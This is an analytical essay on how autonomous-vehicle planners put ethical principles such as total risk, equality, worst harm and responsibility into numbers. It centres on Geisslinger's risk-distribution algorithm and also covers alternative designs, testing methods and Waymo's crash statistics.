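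Even a well-run panel should not be free to approve anything it likes. Limits such as the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics exist partly to protect people from majorities, so a team should apply them before counting votes. Within those limits, surveys help designers find objections they have missed and see which verdicts are contested. Surveys can also settle matters of taste, such as how gently a car should pull away from an empty kerb.

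## Turning principles into numbers

A team has to turn its moral principles into numbers before a car can act on them. The European Commission's expert group recommended shared principles for distributing risk but did not specify how to express them as numbers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns five principles into formulas for a working planner. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023, and the researchers' university, TUM (2023), announced it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly. The planner is worth examining closely because its formulas and code are public, so anyone can check the moral choices behind its numbers.

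### How the planner chooses a path

Ten times a second, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories (paths with speeds) and calculates a risk for each road user on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, ending in a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It scores the trajectories in the best level available with a cost function.
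4. It follows the one with the lowest score, then starts again.

Risk is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm, H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, as a spread of positions around the most likely one. The planner does not account for other uncertainties, such as whether the car has classified an object correctly. If the car misclassified a pedestrian as a vehicle, as Uber's software did in Tempe, the planner would miscalculate her risk.

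Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the formulas are:

- Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)
- H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and Δv_A is the change in A's speed. The researchers estimated the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. c_area reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

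These formulas already contain moral choices. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so a crash certain to break someone's thigh and a crash certain to kill both score 1. Geisslinger and colleagues declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also treated crashes on the two sides of a car as equally harmful, although crashes on the driver's side do more harm on average because someone is always sitting there. A planner that used this difference would treat the passenger's side as the better one to hit. Ignoring it made the estimates somewhat less accurate, which the researchers accepted to avoid a bias against passengers.

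A road user's risk on trajectory u, written R(u), is the highest value that p × H reaches at any moment along it.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The limit in the second step, R_max, stops the car from taking a large risk to save a little time. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows this with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes. With R_max at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it stays behind, even though the planner has no specific rule about scooters. This works only if the planner plans far enough ahead. The test used a horizon of two seconds, and Geisslinger found that one second was too short to assess overtaking properly.

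If every available trajectory exceeds R_max, the car has to choose one anyway. It then ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk.

Like a threshold on swerving, a limit on the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit the total risk. If the limit were 10⁻⁵ for every two seconds of driving, a car that was always at the limit would seriously injure somebody about once every 56 hours. Real cars would usually be far below the limit, but a regulator could not tell from that figure alone how safe a car was. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of R_max open, describing it as a question of how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility.

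### Four terms in one score

For a valid trajectory, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost in the 2022 preprint is:

J_Risk(u) = w_B J_B(u) + w_E J_E(u) + w_M J_M(u) − w_B J_R(u)

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose, and each J measures how badly the trajectory does on one principle. With N road users, whose risks are R₁ to R_N, the terms are:

- **Total risk**, J_B = (R₁ + … + R_N) / N. The researchers call this the Bayes principle. It penalises risk regardless of who bears it.
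- **Equality**, J_E, is the average difference between two road users' risks. The formula adds up the differences for every pair and divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2.
- **Worst harm**, J_M = (the largest H)^γ. This term, which the researchers trace to John Rawls's theory of justice, looks only at the most severe injury that could happen, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the term, which would otherwise be far larger than the others.
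- **Responsibility**, J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_N R_N. Each r is a score from 0 to just under 1 for how far that road user is responsible for the danger. The minus sign in the risk cost means that a responsible person's risk counts for less.

The researchers combine several principles because each leads to bad decisions when used alone. Geisslinger's example against the worst-harm principle is a choice between two options. In the first, two people suffer certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5. In the second, each has a 50 percent chance of an injury of 1.0. The principle selects the first option, although its expected harm is slightly higher. Combining principles avoids such extremes, but which principle prevails then depends on the weights.

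### A worked example

Suppose a car has to pass a cyclist. Path A goes close to the cyclist, while path B leaves more room but takes the car near an empty parked lorry. All the figures are invented.

| | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total-risk term | Equality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Path B | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

These risks are above every limit that Geisslinger tested, so comfort and mobility no longer affect the choice. If only total risk counts, the car takes path A. If total risk has a weight of 1 and equality has a weight of w, path A scores 0.006 + 0.008w and path B scores 0.007 + 0.002w. The car chooses the lower score, so it takes path B once w is more than one-sixth. The cyclist's safety depends on whether w is 0.1 or 0.2, and a commitment to "fairness" does not determine which it should be.

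Giving equality too much weight is also a mistake. Suppose that the lorry blocks path B, and the only alternative to path A is a path C that leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.010 and raises the occupant's to 0.010. Nobody gains from path C, but its equality term is zero, so its total is 0.010 and it beats path A once w is more than one-half. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The same threshold applies with any number of road users, whenever a planner can raise the lowest risk without changing the others. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weights in their simulation, which puts w well above one-half.

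Equal weights do not give the three principles equal influence, because the worst-harm term can be much larger than the other two. Suppose that γ and all three weights are 1, and that the worst possible harm is 0.5 on path A and 0.3 on path B. The total cost is then 0.514 for path A and 0.309 for path B. The worst-harm term makes up 97 percent of path A's cost, so the other two principles hardly affect it.

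A larger exponent corrects this, but it can also change which path the rule selects. With only the total-risk and worst-harm terms, equally weighted, the rule selects path B at an exponent of 9 and path A at an exponent of 10. Geisslinger chose γ empirically to make the term's average size similar to that of the others. But γ also determines how much a remote chance of a terrible injury counts against a likelier chance of a minor one, so an auditor should ask for a justification of γ as well as of the weights.

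### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues include it partly for fairness and partly to discourage people from stepping in front of AVs knowing the cars will stop. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside a person's area, the planner treats that person as responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small responsibility score whatever they do, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

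Suppose that the cyclist in the example swerves to avoid a car door that the AV's sensors cannot see, and that the planner wrongly gives the cyclist a responsibility score of 0.5. Under the preprint's formula, this subtracts 0.005 from the cost of path A and 0.003 from the cost of path B. The equality weight now has to exceed one-half, instead of one-sixth, before path B wins. With a weight of 0.3, the car switches from path B back to path A:

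| Equality weight of 0.3 | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No responsibility score | 0.0084 | 0.0076 | B |
| Score of 0.5, preprint formula | 0.0034 | 0.0046 | A |
| Score of 0.5, dissertation formula | 0.0059 | 0.0061 | A |

The preprint's formula also has a fault that would remain even if every score were correct. The total-risk term divides each person's risk by N, the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. A responsible person's risk is therefore multiplied by 1/N − r, where r is their responsibility score. When r is greater than 1/N, this factor is negative, so the car's cost falls as that person's risk rises. This happens at any score above 0.5 with two road users, and at any score above 0.1 with ten. The preprint states that the algorithm never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formula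 as printed does not guarantee this.

Geisslinger warns in a dissertation that the design "bears substantial danger" for this reason, and divides the responsibility term by N as well. The factor becomes (1 − r)/N, which is always positive. In the example, the threshold for path B is then one-third, so the mistaken score still sends the car down path A. However, the discount can no longer reward endangering someone. A reviewer could have found the fault by trying a few numbers, without taking a position on moral philosophy.

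Even with the corrected formula, a car probably cannot judge responsibility well enough. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that people are liable to bear more of a risk if they voluntarily did something that foreseeably created it and had reasonable alternatives. This supports a discount for a pedestrian who carelessly steps into the road, but not for one who runs into it to escape an attacker and has no reasonable alternative. The two movements can look identical to a car, and both take the pedestrian outside the area that the traffic rules allow. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this case, which they credit to Kauppinen, and reply that no algorithm can have perfect information.

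That reply would be adequate if mistakes were equally likely in both directions, but the planner starts from the traffic rules and so treats every rule-breaker as responsible until it has evidence of an excuse. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and a planner with this term might have given her safety less weight. Children, people with dementia and people who stumble off the kerb would also lose protection through no fault of their own.

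Kauppinen's argument also applies to the people in the car. They chose to travel in a way that endangers others, usually when they had alternatives, so he thinks AVs should shift some risk from bystanders to their users, other things being equal. If the occupant in the example has a responsibility score of 0.5 and the cyclist has a score of zero, the rule selects path B even when equality has no weight. The planner's small responsibility score for motorised road users reflects a similar idea. A car can apply that part of the principle fairly reliably, because it can tell who is in a motor vehicle much more easily than why someone ran. Until cars can judge such reasons more reliably, zero is the safer score for pedestrians and cyclists.

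### What the simulation found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk explicitly. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, their planner imposed much lower risks on vulnerable road users than the selfish one did, and about the same on the AV. But in the crashes that occurred, their planner and the selfish one caused similar harm to other road users. They attribute this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

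Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and tested the principles separately. The figures below are total harm over all 2,000 scenarios, with harm to each person measured on the scale of 0 to 1. The third column of figures is the harm to everyone outside the AV minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | AV | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
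|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish one. Harm to the AV rose by only 0.51, while harm to other road users rose by 1.07, so most of the extra harm fell on people in other vehicles, who had not chosen to ride in an AV. Geisslinger nevertheless describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the AV.

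Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall. Most of the improvement seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, and little from the equality and worst-harm terms. The equality planner protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with the total-risk planner, it raised the AV's harm by 5.42 and reduced everyone else's combined harm by only 0.08, which is close to levelling down. The worst-harm planner is supposed to protect whoever could be hurt most, yet it did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner, probably because it ignores how likely each injury is.

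Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. This reduction is about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners' totals. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ was slightly worse, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic, which followed fixed paths and could not react, so a car that slowed or stopped might be hit by vehicles that would have braked in reality.

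Small differences in the table deserve little confidence. The gap of 0.33 between the combined and selfish totals is less than the harm from one very severe crash. The simulation also could not test the responsibility term, the one most likely to harm someone by mistake, because the other traffic was fixed and only the AV could avoid a collision.

Geisslinger also found that the planners' paths in any one scenario were usually hard to tell apart, so an inspector who watched a few test drives would probably miss differences like those in the table. The code is more useful to an auditor. The researchers' public repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners. A full run takes about 48 hours on suitable hardware, so an outsider could change the weights and see who is hurt in the simulations.

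### Setting the weights with a survey

The 2022 paper proposed that the weights should come from a social consensus, with user studies as the next step, and did not recommend any itself. Geisslinger's survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, had nine questions about risks to two unnamed individuals. In one, option A gives the first person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is the same in both, so the choice depends on the other two principles. Option A has the milder worst harm, while option B spreads the risk more evenly.

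Geisslinger removed people who had answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5 percent for total risk, 34.7 percent for worst harm and 11.7 percent for equality. About four-fifths were men, most were German and few were over 40, as Geisslinger acknowledges. He also points out that an average is a compromise, whereas a consensus would be a setting everyone could accept. Participants were sharply divided over one question that set total risk against worst harm.

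The three principles could account for all nine answers given by 80.6 percent of participants, compared with about 7 percent if they had answered at random. This is good evidence that people were not guessing, but weaker evidence that the planner includes the right principles, because the questions gave no information about other factors, such as who had caused the danger.

The weights may also change meaning when they move from the survey to the planner. In the survey, the worst-harm term had no exponent, and differences in harm were about as large as differences in risk. On the road, collision probabilities are tiny, and the planner uses the exponent γ to shrink the worst-harm term. Participants were not asked about γ, so someone who gave worst harm about a third of the weight could not have known how much influence that weight would have in a car. A follow-up survey could avoid this problem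 by showing people the paths the planner chooses with their weights and asking whether they accept them.

In the worked example, the survey gives equality about 0.22 times the weight of total risk, just above the one-sixth needed for the car to choose path B. Leaving aside the worst-harm term, mistakenly giving the cyclist a responsibility score of only 0.16 would switch the car back to path A, even under the corrected formula. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) found similar sensitivity when it scored four ways of dealing with a cyclist by the reasons of a driver, the cyclist and a policymaker. Small changes in the three parties' weights could abruptly change which trajectory scored best. With equal weights, which may look neutral, overtaking through a small gap scored best and following the cyclist cautiously scored worst.

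A developer should report how much each weight can change before the car makes a different choice. If the choice changes within the range of values that reasonable people hold, it is contested, and the developer should not present it as the result of a calculation.

### Whose estimate of the risk

Even with perfect weights, the planner would still have only the AV's view of the scene. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a manoeuvre can look safe from the AV and dangerous to someone else. An AV that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles will be, while the other driver cannot. The paper also says that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences between road users in uncertainty and crash severity. The objection is fair about uncertainty but overstated about severity, since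 the planner's harm formula distinguishes a cyclist from a car occupant.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner averages the risk as the AV estimates it and the risk as it would appear to each other road user. In 683 simulated scenarios, this reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8 to 22 percent compared with a planner that used only the AV's view, and raised the AV's own risk cost by 7 to 9 percent. The AV also drove more assertively when it estimated that others could predict its movements. In one scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. That is reasonable if the other drivers have seen the AV, but Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand because good models of what other road users can predict don't yet exist. If the planner wrongly assumed that a driver had noticed the AV, it would drive too assertively.

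Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used Geisslinger's formulas to train driving software instead of programming its choices directly. They kept the total-risk, equality and worst-harm terms, left out responsibility, and trained the software on 1,300 scenarios from real traffic. In 75 new scenarios, their best ethical version imposed an average risk of 0.071 on others, compared with 0.099 for the same software trained selfishly and 0.398 for a version trained with no penalty for risk. Results for each version varied widely, so the difference between the ethical and selfish versions is uncertain. With a simpler training method, the ethical version imposed more risk on others than the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158), so using a good formula in training does not guarantee that the software learns to follow it.

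Li and Okhrin's software also had an ordinary reward for driving well, which involved moral choices too. The software gained 25 points for reaching the destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. In this reward, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian was the same as for leaving the road. The ethical terms may have outweighed this in practice, but an auditor who examined only those terms would have missed the equal penalties.

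### Two other designs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of mathematical rules for careful driving that don't weigh one person's risk against another's. A car that always follows them should never cause a crash. For example, the car must stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. It must also avoid a crash that someone else would cause, if it can do so without causing another.

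This is easier to verify than a weighted sum, because a tester can measure the distance. But the required distance depends on assumptions that also need validation. Suppose two cars are travelling at 54 km/h, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² for a one-second response time before braking. The rear car must stay about 38 metres back if the designers assume it will brake at 4 m/s² or more, but only about 26 metres back if they assume at least 6 m/s².

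The larger objection is that cars which rely only on such rules might put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding harm, as early research cited by Geisslinger suggests. The rules also help little in choosing between paths A and B if both are lawful, because they do not compare a small risk to an occupant with a small risk to a cyclist. They could work well as a minimum standard, with a planner like Geisslinger's choosing among the paths that meet it.

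Ethical Valence Theory goes further than Geisslinger's planner in treating people differently. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on the car to be kept safe. A claim is stronger if the person would be hurt more. Each person also has a valence, a weight that reflects what the public finds acceptable. When claims conflict, the car follows a "moral profile" to resolve them. One profile favours the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at severe risk. Others minimise the weighted sum of expected harms, reduce the largest harm, or penalise unequal harms.

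With the weighted-sum profile, the car in the worked example takes path B if the cyclist's valence is more than 1.5 times the occupant's. This number is easier to explain to the public than an equality weight of one-sixth, because it is how much more the cyclist's safety counts. It is also easier to abuse. Evans and colleagues mention age groups and genders as possible criteria for valences, and one of their sample rules makes an exception for children. German law bans such criteria when danger to life is unavoidable. Valences based only on physical vulnerability would be much easier to defend.

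Evans and colleagues do not give values for the valences. They suggest choosing standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and finding the weights that produce those results. This would make the car consistent, but the moral judgment would lie in the chosen answers, which somebody would still have to justify. Developers would also need to test the car on other cases, because it will always appear to behave well in the ones they used to set the weights.

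## Testing a rule before it is used

The table lists tests a team can run on a moral decision rule before using it, in roughly the order the team would run them. The example is a rule for passing cyclists.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | The planner never chooses a gap below the minimum when a wider one is available | Whether the minimum is wide enough |
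| Sensitivity test | How far each weight can move before the car passes differently | Which weights are right |
| Scenario simulation | How the rule behaves in thousands of recorded or invented scenes | How real cyclists react, and scenes nobody thought of |
| Comparison with competent drivers | Whether the car passes as well as a careful person | Whether careful people leave enough room |
| Review by those affected | Which people and harms the team overlooked | How often those harms occur |
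| Supervised road trial | How the whole car behaves in ordinary traffic | Rare events |

### From formal checks to road trials

A formal check uses mathematics to prove that software has a given property. It is useful to prove, for example, that the value of a car's cost function never falls when somebody's risk rises. That check would have exposed the fault in the preprint version of Geisslinger's planner, which could reward the car for endangering a person classed as responsible. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, note that engineers have long considered it infeasible to verify a whole autonomous vehicle this way, and that a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. Formal checks are therefore most useful on small parts, such as the cost function.

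A sensitivity test can cover many scenes at once by varying a weight across the range that reasonable people defend and counting the scenes in which the car's choice changes. The dispute over that weight matters little if the choice changes in one scene out of a thousand, but somebody has to settle it if the choice changes in 300.

Simulation, such as the 2,000-scenario comparison of Geisslinger's planner, lets testers create situations that would be too dangerous on a road. Matched pairs of scenes are especially useful. For example, a tester can run a scene with a pedestrian on foot, then repeat it with a pedestrian in a wheelchair moving at the same speed. If the car brakes later for the person in the wheelchair, testers can recognize the fault without a moral theory.

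De Freitas and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing AVs somewhat as examiners test drivers. People who pass a driving test are presumed to have the common sense to handle new situations, but the researchers argue against presuming this of AVs. They would replace trolley-style dilemmas with realistic situations that reveal whether a car has that common sense. For example, an examiner might roll a ball into the road to see whether the car slows in case a child is following it.

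Testing a car against competent drivers works well where those drivers agree. Where they disagree, the examiner has no agreed answer to mark against, and where they share a bad habit, such as yielding less to some pedestrians, the car could pass by copying it. The choice of driver also matters. techyes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes simulations in which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the road. That is a harder standard than the average driver, but it mainly tests reactions, and an attentive driver can still pass a cyclist too closely. Menon and Alexander add that developers make their decisions long before a crash, without time pressure, so those decisions should be measurably better than a driver's.

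Reviewers who cycle or use a wheelchair may see at once that a car leaves too little room beside a parked lorry. But a few reviewers cannot consent for everyone else on the street. Menon and Alexander also point out that informed consent requires an accurate idea of the risk, which the public may not have.

Road trials are good at measuring common conflicts. If an AV passes 20 cyclists every 1,000 miles, a 50,000-mile trial would record 1,000 passes. If 50 of those were too close, the true share would probably lie between about 4 and 6.5 percent, which is precise enough to act on. But the same trial would almost certainly include no collision with a cyclist, even if the rule would cause dozens a year across a large fleet. A trial also exposes people who never agreed to it, and the safeguard may fail. Uber's car was on a supervised trial in Tempe when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

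### The limit of counting miles

If fatal crashes happen randomly at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n miles with no fatal crash, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to AVs in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that an AV was no worse would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles. One fatal crash changes the upper bound to about 4.7/n, which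 raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Short records without a severe crash are easy to overrate. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, while typical drivers would have averaged about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. With that average, typical drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time (e^(−1.2)). Waymo's Atlanta figures for less severe crashes are much better evidence because those crashes are more common.

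Testing how an AV handles rare moral conflicts takes far more driving. Suppose an AV meets a case like the stalled car, in which every path endangers somebody, once every 10 million miles. A regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the car chooses wrongly in fewer than 1 in 100 such cases. The car would have to handle about 300 of them without a wrong choice, which would take about 3 billion miles of driving. Waymo's whole fleet, at its current 4 million miles a week, would need about 14 years to drive that far. If the conflict arose once every 100 million miles, the fleet would need about 144 years.

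Developers would also change the software many times in those years, and miles driven before a rule changed provide little evidence about the new version. The larger problem is that testers can't count wrong choices without knowing which choices are wrong, and they can't learn that from more miles when people disagree about the right choice.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer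 Serious Crashes* (2026).

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that used a stricter comparison, with the newest generation of human-driven cars.

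| Evidence | Driverless miles | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human benchmark | 82% in injury crashes |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same cities and years | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All human-driven cars | 92% in bodily-injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Newest human-driven cars | 90% in bodily-injury claims |

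Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that AV crash records are much harder to sort through than human ones. The IIHS researchers had to read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judge which ones a person would have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), they kept 22 percent, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203. Misjudging a few descriptions could not have closed that gap, though IIHS calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

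The result also varies by city. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a rate slightly higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in police reporting may explain some of this variation, and objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. The comparison with the newest cars only partly answers that objection, because people who drink or text also drive new cars.

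Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But empty miles cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo's injury rate and the human one. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and nobody outside its cars got hurt, counting only the occupied miles would double its injury rate from 18 to 36 percent of the human rate.

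There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do where they operate. But that evidence is about the car's overall performance, which can be good even if one of its rules is bad. For example, Waymo had to recall its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company also treats its safety record as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its software is ready.

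### Fewer injuries and how the rest are shared

Waymo's record shows how its cars compare with human drivers, but validating a moral decision rule requires comparing a car with the same car under a different rule. In this invented example, two rules produce the same headline result.

| Injuries a year | Human drivers | AVs with rule A | AVs with rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 8 | 15 |
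| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Either company could announce an 80 percent reduction in injuries. But people outside vehicles suffer most of the remaining injuries under rule A and a quarter of them under rule B. A third rule could reduce injuries in vehicles to 5 but raise injuries to pedestrians and cyclists to 35. The total of 40 would be far below the figure for human drivers, even though walking and cycling had become more dangerous.

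Waymo's own breakdown is reassuring on this last point. Waymo reports the reductions below, and the final column follows from them by simple arithmetic.

| Person injured | Reduction in injury crashes | Crashes avoided | Crashes that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93% | 76 | About 6 |
| Cyclist | 84% | 48 | About 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 84% | 32 | About 6 |

All three groups seem to have benefited greatly. The counts are too small to show whether cyclists benefited less than pedestrians, since 9 crashes are compatible with a true average from about 4 to 17. They are also too small to reveal a rule that allows close passes slightly too often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. This approach could help because it requires no mileage data and so can include every company that reports crashes. A regulator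 could compare the mix of victims in the same way, although a change in the mix would not show whether anyone's risk had risen.

Defenders of AVs can reply that reducing injuries matters more than any of this. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he contrasts the demand for flawless AVs with the quiet acceptance of deaths that human drivers cause. Menon and Alexander cite research estimating that introducing AVs once they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are much safer, would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years.

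The reply is a convincing argument for allowing the cars under rule A, which is safer than human driving for both groups. Each year spent perfecting that rule would lead to 80 avoidable injuries. The reply is less convincing for the third rule, which makes one group worse off. It also gives no reason to prefer rule A to rule B, because the total number of injuries is the same under both. Once a car is clearly safer than the drivers it replaces, much of the remaining decision is how to distribute the remaining risk.

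### Safety cases for ethics

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Menon and Alexander extend the method to ethics. They start from the British legal requirement to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that requirement while exposing different people to the risk, so choosing between them is an ethical decision. Engineers have had no standard place to record that decision.

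Their ethical safety case asks developers to show four things:

1. They have stated their ethical requirements explicitly and without contradiction.
2. They have carried the intent of those requirements into the detailed design.
3. The car meets the requirements, with evidence.
4. They will find and deal with later behaviour that conflicts with the requirements, for example after the software learns or the roads change.

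For the second step, Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which gives priority to reducing some risks over others. Under one profile, fairness in improvement, developers aim to reduce everyone's risk by a similar amount compared with human driving. Rule B comes close, with reductions of 79 and 83 percent. Under another, fairness in outcome, developers aim to make the remaining risks similar, so they reduce the highest risks first. Whether rule B makes the remaining risks similar depends on how much people walk, cycle and drive. Testers can't check a promise of "fairness" until the developer chooses between the two.

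The method also asks developers to record their motives, including selfish ones. For example, a company might reduce common minor crashes to protect its reputation, even if the car then occasionally fails to detect an object. Recording this motive lets a regulator question it. However, developers can still document a bad rule as neatly as a good one. They must argue that the car's ethics fit the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it drives, and the moral case for the rule depends mostly on that claim. Suitable evidence includes regulations, public consultations and academic papers, which often conflict. Menon and Alexander had not yet applied the method to a working case.

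Published standards leave the same gap, so a company could choose rule A while following both UL 4600 and ISO 39003. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists what it should cover, but it sets no passing threshold for safety and excludes the ethics of release decisions. ISO 39003, a 2023 international standard on the ethics of AV safety, offers guidance on what designers should consider but does not prescribe what the car should decide.

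### Checking each path against human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology propose a check on individual manoeuvres in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They score each path from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space. The path's total score is B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃), where each S is one person's score and each w is that person's weight. B is a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal and is zero if any weight is zero.

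The balance factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and cannot change which path scores best. It therefore cannot make the car leave the cyclist more room, though a reviewer can use it to spot lopsided weights.

A companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), describes a car that looks for a new path whenever any of three similar scores drops below 0.7. In the single simulated test, the car was behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road where the rules forbade using the other lane. Without the score check, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the check, the car looked for a new path when the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. It then crossed into the other lane, passed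 the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds overall.

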